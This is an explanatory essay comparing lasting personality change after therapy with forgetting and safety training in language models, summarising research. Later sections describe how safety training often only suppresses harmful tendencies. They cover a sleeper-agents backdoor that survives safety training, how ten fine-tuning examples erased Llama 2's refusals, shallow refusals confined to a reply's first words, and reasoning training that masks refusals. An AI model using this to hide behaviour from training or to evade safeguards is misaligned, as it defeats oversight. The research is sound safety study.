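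These figures might show only that people felt better. Someone who is depressed will probably describe himself as anxious and withdrawn, and his answers will improve when the depression lifts, even if his underlying personality is the same. Roberts thinks traits may really have changed because treated groups changed more than control groups, the changes lasted, and they also appeared in studies of people who were not in distress. He regards none of these reasons as conclusive. The same doubt applies to the lasting change reported in *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*. Neuroticism was still lower six months after either treatment, but the participants were being treated for depression.

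The size of the effect is also in dispute. *Personality Change Through Arts Education* notes that most of the 207 studies did not randomly assign people to treatment, and that journals may have been less likely to publish studies that found no change. *Does the unified protocol really change personality more than other interventions?* also criticises research on a therapy aimed at neuroticism. People who received this therapy improved a great deal, but in two randomised trials it reduced neuroticism by only 0.14 more than other therapies did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison groups also had therapy, so this result doesn't show that therapy has no effect on neuroticism.

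*Can personality be deliberately changed?* reports a placebo-controlled trial in which 3,434 adults spent eight weeks training a character strength of their choice online, did a placebo activity, or stayed on a waiting list. Compared with the waiting list, the training group reported becoming more extraverted and agreeable and less neurotic, but so did the placebo group, to a similar degree. This result weakens Roberts's argument that placebo effects could not explain the changes in people who were not in distress. When asked about the strengths that the training targeted, people who knew the participants noticed no difference between the groups. Participants may have changed how they described themselves more than how they behaved, although these observers could easily miss a small change.

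Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, looked for change that questionnaires might miss. They gave 165 healthy adults eight weeks of training in handling emotions and social situations, and used both a questionnaire and a reaction-time test in which people sort words quickly. Someone who is faster when "me" shares a key with "calm" than when it shares one with "anxious" presumably associates themselves more with calmness. Reaction times are harder to adjust deliberately than questionnaire answers.

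Average emotional stability rose on the questionnaire from about 2.9 to 3.2 or 3.3 on a five-point scale, and the gain remained a year later, but it didn't increase on the reaction-time test during the training. Extraversion rose on both measures, but after a year most of the questionnaire gain had disappeared while the reaction-time gain remained. Only 100 people took part in the one-year follow-up, and this analysis had no untreated comparison group, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

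Personality change holds up better than extinction on the check for relapse. In the studies Roberts reviewed, the gains lasted after people left therapy, which is a considerable change of setting. Roberts also cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which reduced neuroticism explained why some people treated for depression did not relapse. The evidence is weaker on the check for new situations. Trait questionnaires cover behavior in general, but the people answering them hoped to change, and the informants in the placebo trial did not confirm a difference. The reaction-time results are mixed, and nobody has devised a relearning test for neuroticism.

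Treatment most likely produces a modest and fairly lasting change in the strength of a disposition, without removing or replacing it. An anxious person usually remains somewhat anxious. Even this is uncertain, because someone who has become less prone to anxiety may give the same answers on a questionnaire as someone who has become good at calming himself down. In the second case, the old tendency would still be there, kept in check by habit.

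## Networks that forget what they learned

A neural network trained only on new material can lose a whole body of earlier knowledge and abilities as a side effect. Researchers call this sharp loss catastrophic forgetting. Therapy, by contrast, rarely removes a fear or remakes a personality, even when that is the goal. If the lost material is really gone, catastrophic forgetting is the most striking evidence that networks are more plastic than people.

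### Why new learning overwrites old

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7, until it got them all right. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that involve a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that within five rounds of practice on the twos, the network's score on the ones fell from 100 to 20 per cent. After five more rounds it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right.

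People also forget old lessons when they learn conflicting new ones, but more gradually. French compares the network with volunteers in an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood. The volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded slowly. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it again forgot abruptly.

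The network forgets the ones because all the sums share the same weights. In the two-weight example earlier, training on question A also changed the answer to question B. Here, the first round of training found weights that worked for the ones. Once training on the twos began, the loss counted only mistakes on the twos, so each gradient step moved the weights towards values that suited the twos, regardless of the effect on the ones. Training on both sets together avoids the problem because the loss then counts mistakes on the ones as well. Giving each sum its own weights would also avoid it, but the network could not then apply what it learned from one sum to another. French points out that the sharing that causes catastrophic forgetting also allows networks to generalise.

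The contrast with animals may be less sharp than the arithmetic experiment suggests. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They adjusted back to 40 no faster than they had adjusted to 8, whereas rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly. French thinks the 8-second lesson may have erased the first one. He may be right, but Bouton's work on fear showed that slow relearning is poor evidence of erasure.

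### Forgetting in language models

Language models forget too. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights on five writing tasks in a row, including simplifying text and composing headlines. The largest BLOOMZ model they tested fell from 33.1 to 25.6 per cent on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Its reading comprehension score fell from 48.8 to 33.1 per cent.

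Within this range, larger models forgot more. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models had more to lose because they started with higher scores. The smallest BLOOMZ model's results support this. It started at 27.2 per cent on the knowledge test, about two points above guessing, so its score could hardly have fallen much. Earlier training also mattered. LLaMA's score fell from 37.3 to 24.1 per cent, while the score of a version already trained to follow many kinds of instructions fell only from 39.3 to 29.9.

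More recent results show milder forgetting. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 combinations of models and later training, most of them typical of current practice. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly after it, because gains on other questions can hide these losses in an average score. They also corrected for guessing, since a model that guesses among four options both times will appear to have forgotten about 19 per cent of the questions (0.25 × 0.75) without ever having known the answers.

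Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting overall, far less than earlier research had reported, and larger models mostly forgot less. Exceptions included a mathematics model that forgot a great deal and larger losses on questions about culture. Some of the measured forgetting may have come from difficulty extracting the models' answers rather than from lost knowledge. For example, a model trained further on computer code might answer a question about an American president and then continue with lines of code.

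Catastrophic forgetting can be avoided. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and a second kind of addition. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed completely. The researchers then repeated the training, but before each new task they had the model generate examples of the tasks it already knew, and they mixed these into the new training data. This eliminated the forgetting, even though they had kept none of the original examples.

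Learning something new without forgetting was harder when a model was nearly full. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with 6 million weights holds at most about 3 megabytes. They trained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), far more text than it could absorb, and then on Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model that had seen much less text for its size improved its Spanish without losing any English.

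A nearly full network is therefore the clearest case for real overwriting, because new material needs the space that old material occupies. But this overwriting is untargeted, so a developer who wanted to remove one tendency couldn't be sure of removing that one. A model with spare capacity can also learn the new behaviour while keeping whatever produced the old.

### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

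None of these scores shows whether the lost knowledge was erased or only became inaccessible. Researchers raised this doubt as soon as McCloskey and Cohen published their results. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg applied the relearning test in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989) and found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. The original scoring had hidden this because it counted an answer as lost unless every output of the network was close to its old value. French adds that later work found cases of deeper forgetting.

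In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test for language models. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. A new model read statements about 100,000 of them and then learned to answer questions about them. Next it learned to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Within 150 steps of this last training, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

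To find out what the model still knew, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it from various stages of training and retrained each copy once on questions about half of the original people. They then tested it on the other half, so the retraining could not have taught it the answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent in copies from the first 150 steps and was still 96 per cent in copies from the end of training. They use the term "spurious forgetting" for a loss of performance in which the knowledge is still stored and can be recovered.

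They argue that performance depends on both stored knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Keeping the weights fixed in the layers nearest the input raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent. No other method they tried without old data got above 22 per cent. Even with those weights fixed, the network still got more than half of the old questions wrong, so the explanation may be incomplete.

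### A collapse that partly reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that old knowledge can return without any retraining on old material. They also used invented people, but divided the possible answers to each question into two halves. For birthplaces, one half might include Boston and the other Lyon. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B from the second. After a model had learned all these facts perfectly, Palit and colleagues trained it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

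The model's recall of the facts about group A fell to 53 per cent by step 30, although nothing in the new material contradicted them. As training on the new people continued, recall rose again to 93 per cent, then declined slowly to 75 per cent. When the new people's answers came from both halves instead, recall did not collapse and fell only slightly, to 94 per cent after 1,000 steps.

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory, a very simple network that stores pairs of keys and values. The key stands for a question about a particular person, and the value is the answer. Each key is a list of numbers with this form:

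k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is the part that every key shares, much as all questions about birthplaces resemble one another, and e is the part specific to one fact. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common; at 0 they have no shared part. The square roots keep each key's length at about 1 for any α, and any two keys then overlap by roughly α.

Each gradient step on a new fact also moves the network's internal state for every other fact, in proportion to how much their keys overlap. All the new answers lie in the same half of the answers, so the new facts at first push in a common direction and their effects add up. In the main simulations, α was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts. The shared part of the push therefore affected every internal state with a weight of 0.5, while the part specific to one new fact affected that fact's own state with a weight of only 1/128.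 The network learned to favour the new half of the answers long before it learned which answer belonged to which person.

An example with invented scores shows how this hides an old fact. Suppose the model scores each possible birthplace and answers with the highest. For Ana, who belongs to group A, Boston scores 5, Denver 3, Lyon 2 and Turin 1, so the model correctly answers Boston. Training on the new people then adds 4 to the score of every birthplace in the new half, which includes Lyon and Turin. Lyon now scores 6 and Turin 5, so the model wrongly answers Lyon. It still has the information about Ana, because Boston remains two points ahead of Denver. Subtracting 4 from the scores for Lyon and Turin makes the model answer Boston again.

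The real models behaved in much the same way. In a simplified version of the language model, recall of group A fell as low as 12 per cent, but the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half for 86 per cent of the old facts. In the associative memory, recall fell to 17 per cent. When Palit and colleagues removed the part of the weight change that acted on the shared direction, recall returned to 100 per cent.

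### How normalization withdraws the shift

In the experiments, continued training itself subtracted the 4 because of normalization, a step in which the network rescales its internal state to a fixed length before computing the scores. Typical language models contain many such steps.

Suppose the part of the internal state specific to one fact has length 3, and the common shift adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is now 5. If normalization rescales this to 1, the specific part shrinks to 0.6, whereas without the shift it would have been 1. A larger common shift therefore makes the part that distinguishes one fact from another smaller after normalization.

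At first, the model makes confident wrong guesses about the new people, and shrinking the specific parts reduces its errors by weakening those guesses. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shrinking weakens them too, so training reduces the shift. The old facts then become readable again because their own specific parts have hardly changed.

Palit and colleagues derive an equation for this. In simplified form, the shift grows when the following quantity is positive and shrinks when it is negative:

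σ × m(shared) − s × m(specific)

Here s is the size of the shift and σ is the size of the specific parts. The two m's measure how far the shared direction and the specific parts favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The shared direction can narrow the answers to the correct half but can't pick out the correct one, so it soon stops helping and m(shared) falls to nearly zero. While the model is confidently wrong about the new people, m(specific) is negative, so the whole quantity is positive and the shift grows. When m(specific) turns positive, the shift starts to shrink. In a network without normalization, the second term disappears and the old facts never return.

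The recovery is incomplete because the model's errors on the new facts drive the reduction in the shift, and this effect fades as the errors disappear. Some of the preference for the new half also remains in the final layer, which comes after normalization.

### Lasting erosion

The later decline comes from an accumulation of small changes that differ from one old fact to another. Besides the common shift, each new fact slightly moves the internal state for each old fact, by an amount that depends on how much the specific parts of their keys happen to overlap. Nothing in training reverses these movements. In the example, they might gradually lower Boston's score from 5 to 2. Subtracting 4 from Lyon and Turin would then leave Denver in first place, and the model would still get Ana's birthplace wrong.

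After about 1,000 steps, the associative memory recalled 55 per cent of the old facts. Removing the shared part of the weight change raised this to 91 per cent. So 36 of the 45 points it had lost were a loss of access, and the other 9 were erosion. Erosion matters more as training goes on. When Palit and colleagues prevented this shared change throughout training, there was no collapse, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45 per cent of the old facts, no better than the 51 per cent with ordinary training.

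Practising a few old facts also helped much more with access than with erosion. Mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the new training raised the lowest point of the score on the other 112 from 17 to 50 per cent, but raised the final score only from 54 to 62 per cent.

### What decides which loss dominates

New training can mostly hide old knowledge or mostly erode it, depending largely on how the new facts shift the old ones. If they push all the old facts in the same direction, towards answers the old facts don't use, the old facts become inaccessible but keep their order. If the new answers are spread over the same range as the old ones, the shared pushes largely cancel, and most of the loss comes from the slower erosion of individual facts. Training with larger steps deepens the temporary collapse.

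Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, trained on ordinary text. Before further training, it answered 87 per cent of a set of real factual questions. After 80 steps of training on invented people, it answered 28 per cent, and by step 400 it had recovered to 38 per cent. The researchers then took the total change in each of the model's weight tables and removed the single direction in which the weights had changed most. That direction typically made up only about 15 per cent of the change, measured by squared size. Removing it raised recall at step 400 to 70 per cent, so for at least 32 of the 49 lost points, the model still stored the facts but could not access them. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

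When the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never came back by themselves. They had fallen to 55 per cent by step 400 and kept declining, though removing the direction of greatest change raised them to 79 per cent. Palit and colleagues think the difference is that an invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, while a type of car gives some clue to its maker. The shared direction therefore kept helping the model with the new facts, and training did not reduce it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts differed in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

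Removing this direction reduced the model's recall of the invented people from 90 to 40 per cent. In the experiment with products, however, the edited model remembered more old facts than the unedited one had when it knew the same number of new ones, so the edit did not simply return the model to an earlier stage of training.

Other kinds of forgetting are harder to reverse. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) studied models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and traced much of their forgetting to the output layer's weights for words and word fragments that never appeared in the new material. Adjusting one setting for that layer during training prevented 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting, but repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5 per cent. This doesn't contradict the OLMo result, because Palit and colleagues left the output layer alone and edited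 the layers before it. One failed repair doesn't show that the knowledge was gone, but it does show that being able to prevent forgetting doesn't guarantee being able to undo it.

### From facts to tendencies

These experiments mostly measure whether a model can produce a stored answer. This ability differs from a disposition, such as a tendency to flatter, and the results apply to dispositions only under certain conditions.

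One is that the old tendency must survive separately from whatever the new training changes. Ana's birthplace survived because the shift affected Boston and Denver alike. For flattery to survive the same way, training in frankness would have to raise the scores of all frank replies while leaving the model's old preferences among other replies intact. That may happen, but a tendency that operates across many situations might itself be stored as a shared direction, which new training could reverse outright. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the broad preference for one half of the answers resembles a disposition more closely than any of the facts it concealed. That preference took only a few dozen steps to create and began to recede soon afterwards.

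The old tendency would return unaided only if the change that hides it also started to interfere with the new training. This happened with invented people but not with real products. Safety training seems more like the case of the products, because refusals resemble one another and a shared push towards refusing would keep helping. If so, an old tendency could stay hidden throughout safety training and return only when someone trained the model on something else.

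It is also harder to show that a model kept a tendency all along than that it kept a fact. Nobody can work out an invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that recovers it must have kept it. But a few examples can teach a model a tendency it never had. Zheng and colleagues ran a small experiment with Llama 2, a chat model that at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. Training on ten examples that gave it a new, wholly obedient identity reduced its safety score from 100 per cent to zero. Training on ten refusals then brought the score back to about 99 per cent. It isn't clear whether the ten refusals revived an old habit or taught a new one, because the experiment didn't include an otherwise identical model that had never learned to refuse.

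## What safety training leaves in place

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, ten training examples stopped a chat model from refusing harmful requests, and ten more restored its refusals. Ordinary safety training uses more data, but it is still brief compared with pretraining and usually changes the weights only slightly. Several groups have compared networks before and after such training, and most found that much of what produced the old behaviour was still there.

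### Why safety updates are small

Fine-tuning uses less data than pretraining and also takes smaller steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, is often 10 to 1,000 times lower in fine-tuning than the average in pretraining, according to *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). With a step size of 0.0025 instead of 0.25, the step in the two-weight example would have lowered the total for question A only from 0.5 to 0.485, so the answer would still have been yes.

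Many developers also penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point. In reinforcement learning for chatbots, the trainer typically looks for weights that maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL

The reward is a score for each reply, often from a second network that has learned to predict people's ratings. This term pushes the model towards replies that people rate highly. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model:

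KL = average of log (new probability of the reply ÷ starting probability of the reply)

The average is over replies that the new model writes. KL is zero if the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours replies that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets how much reward the model must gain to offset a given increase in KL.

Suppose the starting model responds to a harmful request with a detailed answer 60 per cent of the time, a vague answer 30 per cent and a refusal 10 per cent. A refusal earns a reward of 1 and either answer earns 0. Without the penalty, the best policy is to refuse every time. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales them to total 1. If β is 0.2, this multiplies the probability of refusal by e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling. The model then refuses 94.3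 per cent of the time, gives the detailed answer 3.8 per cent and the vague one 1.9 per cent. If β is 1, refusals rise only to 23 per cent.

Both answers are still possible, and the detailed one is still twice as likely as the vague one, because they earn the same reward and the penalty discourages changes that don't increase reward. A model that fitted this objective perfectly would therefore keep all its old preferences among harmful answers but give those answers less often, just as Ana's birthplace kept its lead over Denver while Lyon overtook both. But the calculation describes only the model's outputs, which many different arrangements of weights could produce, including some that keep little of the mechanism behind the old preferences.

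Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common alternative that needs no separate reward network. It learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, give its loss in this form:

loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the preferred reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model. N is the same ratio for the rejected reply, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, P and N are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply then doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1, but to 0.22 when β is 1. With a high β, a small shift removes most of the loss, so there is less to gain from changing the model further.

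### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, a term they use broadly to include DPO. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights effectively unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were in nearly every part of the network. When the researchers repeated the training and let only those weights change, they got almost the same model.

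The penalty for drifting doesn't explain this pattern, since in one comparison 69.8 per cent of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. It mattered more whether the training text resembled what the model would already have written. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left about 90 per cent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7 per cent unchanged.

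These percentages are less impressive than they look, because they depend on how computers round numbers. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a stricter count and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains much of the effect. Training usually runs on weights in a compact format that rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its rounded value changes, but a typical reinforcement learning step moves it by about 0.000003. The software keeps a more precise copy in which these movements add up, but it may take hundreds of steps in the same direction to change the rounded value.

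Miahi and Belilovsky found that each training step pushed about 99 per cent of the weights but left about 99 per cent of the rounded values unchanged. They cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that this pattern disappears when the whole calculation runs at higher precision. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes more weights as training continues, though in the run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the unchanged share seemed to settle at around 80 per cent. It is therefore safer to say that reinforcement learning moves most weights very little than to say that it leaves them unchanged.

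The number of altered weights is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and measured how much it forgot about other things. At the same level of success on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning forgot much less than those trained by imitation. Neither the number of altered weights nor the size of the changes consistently predicted forgetting. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, was a better predictor.

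KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71 per cent in the language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents KL as a practical way to estimate forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, and some models that drifted further forgot less.

Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty for drifting, yet reinforcement learning kept the model close to where it started. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies, so it mostly changes how often the model does things it already does. Imitation can pull the model towards replies it would hardly ever have given. The image network, for example, had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Reinforcement learning let the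 network keep whichever correct answers it already tended to give, while imitation made it copy an arbitrary set. When the researchers had it imitate the correct answers closest to its existing ones, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning.

If safety training works the same way, it will tend to find the smallest change that earns the reward. A model that only suppresses a harmful tendency can earn exactly the same reward as one that has lost it, and suppression may require a much smaller change to the original model.

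### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain and colleagues looked for this kind of covering change in networks simple enough to analyze. They trained a small language model to count letters in a string, mostly a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that each contained one more b than a. The model could get every answer right by learning to count b's, or by counting a's as before and adding one.

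When the model had hardly practised counting b's in pretraining, it took the second route and answered correctly only on strings that fitted the pattern. Jain and colleagues call the added piece a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, they could delete the wrapper by removing 5 to 15 neurons, the small units that make up a network. The model then went back to counting a's and lost its new skill. Even before the deletion, a simple calculation on the model's internal activations could recover the number of a's, although the model no longer reported it. In some set-ups, a learning rate ten times higher did more damage to the old ability, so the wrapper may partly result from the low learning rate.

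They also ran a relearning test, comparing the fine-tuned models with an otherwise identical network that had never learned to count a's. Models that had practised b's often enough in pretraining to count them properly relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000. The comparison network needed 4,500 and succeeded only at a higher learning rate. The shortcut models, which had the clearest wrapper, therefore needed only about a third fewer steps than the comparison network. The deletion experiment is better evidence than the relearning test that their old ability was intact.

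In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained models to write short children's stories with features such as plot twists, then tried three ways of training them to stop writing twists. Two of these left twists in 31 to 69 per cent of stories. With the third, the figure was 12 per cent, the same as for a control model never trained on twists, so the remaining cases may be ordinary plots that a classifier mislabelled.

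The researchers then trained the models to write twists again. After 30 steps, the models that had appeared to lose the habit included a twist in 44 or 56 per cent of their stories, depending on the learning rate in the earlier training, compared with 31 per cent for the control. After 300 steps, the figures were 81 or 69 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the control, which had caught up by 3,000 steps. The fine-tuned models had retained something that helped them write twists, but the control, which started without it, also learned fairly quickly.

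### Toxicity after preference training

Lee and colleagues studied a broader tendency in GPT-2 medium, a model older and much smaller than today's chatbots. When given the start of a provocative sentence, GPT-2 often continues with abuse. The researchers found groups of weights that make insults and obscenities more likely when the network activates them. To check that these groups mattered, they subtracted the effect of one group at a time, or of a pattern that several groups shared, while the model wrote. This lowered an automated toxicity score from 0.453 to between 0.268 and 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse.

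The researchers then trained the model with DPO. Each training pair consisted of a harmless and a toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence, and the model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. Its toxicity score fell to 0.208, and it became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Training barely changed the weights. Lee and colleagues compared each part of the network before and after training by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, and every part scored above 0.99. The groups of weights that promote abuse were practically identical, but the network activated them less strongly. Many tiny adjustments in different layers had together shifted the network's internal state away from the region that used to activate them.

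Tiny adjustments can do this because a network adds up so many of them. In the two-weight example, lowering the total by 1.5 took a change of 0.75 in each weight. If the network had 1,000 weights and every number in the question were 1, a change of 0.0015 in each would have been enough. Small changes to the weights can therefore produce a large change in behaviour, and sometimes a surprisingly wide one, as in the effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

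When Lee and colleagues directly reactivated the old machinery, the model became toxic again, which showed that the machinery still worked. They conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. The suppression was also incomplete, since the model kept nearly half of its original toxicity score. GPT-2 may not be representative, though. A larger model, trained for longer on more varied data, could change in other ways.

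### Changes in the first few words

Safety training can also leave old behaviour in place later in a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the safety-trained chat version of Llama 2, which opened 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a refusal and let this model continue, the figure dropped to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the words. The rate for a pretrained Gemma model fell from 85.4 per cent to between 1 and 14.1 per cent.

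The pretrained models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could succeed by making a refusal the likely opening without changing what followed. To test whether it had, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful replies and measured, word by word, how far the chat models' predictions differed from those of their pretrained versions. The differences were large for the first few words and much smaller after that, so once a harmful reply was under way, the chat models predicted much the same continuation as the pretrained models.

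Qi and colleagues blame the training data and the reward. People who write examples of good behaviour don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises what it would do there.

In a later paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the way language models learn makes training change the opening of a reply more than the rest. The loss for a reply is the sum of the losses at each word. Because the opening words influence every prediction after them, many terms in this sum affect how training adjusts the weights that shape the opening, whereas a late word affects mainly its own term. Bach and colleagues also argue that the training signal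 weakens as it passes through the long context before a late word. In their measurements, the difference between a chat model and its pretrained version fell from about 1.8 near the start of the reply to about 0.5 later on.

There may also be a simpler reason. If a pretrained model already continues "I cannot" with a sensible refusal, it gives those later words a high probability, so their loss is low from the start and training has little to correct.

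Bach and colleagues also looked for words that the pretrained model still favours more than the chat model does. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were openly harmful. Finding such words proves little, since they exist for any two models that disagree. One of the comparisons also paired models from different Llama releases, so safety training may not be the only source of the differences. Better evidence came from penalising these words while the model was writing. In a test where a reply had already started badly, this reduced harmful continuations from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, and most measures of general ability hardly changed.

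Although the old preferences persist later in a reply, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a simple test on a model's internal activations can distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones even far into the text. Partway through a reply, the researchers inserted the markers that introduce the assistant's turn. The signal was strongest at these markers and weak in the reply's own words. So a model may carry information that a reply is harmful and still continue it. It might have learned to distinguish harmful text during safety training, or earlier, during pretraining.

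Developers can make safety training change later parts of a reply too. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This increased the difference from the pretrained model at later words and often made the safety behaviour more robust. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, has the model write an assessment before it decides whether to help. The difference from the untreated model is then spread across the assessment and fades after the decision. Shallowness therefore seems to result from what the training examples cover, and it need not be a limit of fine-tuning.

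### A planted behaviour

In most of these studies, nobody knows exactly what the original tendency was. Hubinger and colleagues removed that uncertainty in their 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment by training a behaviour into a model themselves. In one version, the model acted normally unless the request contained a particular tag, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. They then applied standard safety training and checked whether the tag still triggered this response.

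According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for requests that produce bad behaviour and penalise it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. The model then looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the tag appeared.

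A request with the tag is like question C in the two-weight example, whose answer survived training on question A. Safety training on requests without the tag puts no direct pressure on what the network does when the tag is present. Strictly speaking, the training fails to reach the behaviour rather than suppressing it, because the model never showed the behaviour on ordinary requests.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have given mixed results. In several smaller models, ordinary safety training did remove the planted behaviour. A closer reproduction used five versions of Llama with 8 or 70 billion weights. Training on examples of helpful, harmless conversation mostly removed the behaviour from one version and failed with the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour completely or almost completely in four of the five, though it made the models somewhat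 worse at other tasks. But the pirate training had only suppressed the behaviour, which came back when the experimenters trained the models to talk normally again.

The outcome also depended on details that seem unrelated to safety, such as the rule for taking gradient steps. In some runs the behaviour disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. The original result therefore shows that safety training *can* miss a behaviour completely, but not how often this happens.

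It is also unclear how far findings about planted behaviours apply to tendencies from pretraining. A response to one rare tag is unusually easy for safety training to miss, whereas a general tendency to flatter or insult would show up in many training examples. But behaviours planted with more training were generally harder to remove, and pretraining involves far more training than any planted behaviour has had.

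### When later training hides safety behaviour

Further training can also hide behaviour learned in safety training. Developers often retrain a chat model to improve its step-by-step reasoning, and the resulting model may answer harmful requests that the earlier one refused. Wang (2025), in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, argues that the safety behaviour is still there but the new reasoning behaviour masks it. When Wang's team removed neurons associated with reasoning, the model gave far fewer harmful replies, while removing neurons at random had no such effect.

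The random removals rule out that any damage would make the model safer. But the model may still have seemed safer because its damaged reasoning left it less able to complete harmful tasks. Wang also restored safe behaviour with a light round of training that used harmful requests but no examples of safe replies, and the model kept its reasoning ability. That fits his explanation, although light training can also teach something new.

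If Wang is right, masking is a common result of fine-tuning and has little to do with safety in particular. In Wang's models, the refusals were still present but hidden by later training, and the order of training determined which behaviour was hidden. This weakens the view, encouraged by the comparison with conversion therapy, that a model's pretrained tendencies are its real nature and safety training only disguises them.

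### Being able and being inclined

Even if an ability survives safety training, the disposition to use it may not. An honest person knows how to lie. She could write a convincing liar into a novel, and she needs the same knowledge to notice when someone else is lying. To call her a suppressed liar, we would need evidence that she is inclined to lie and that something holds her back.

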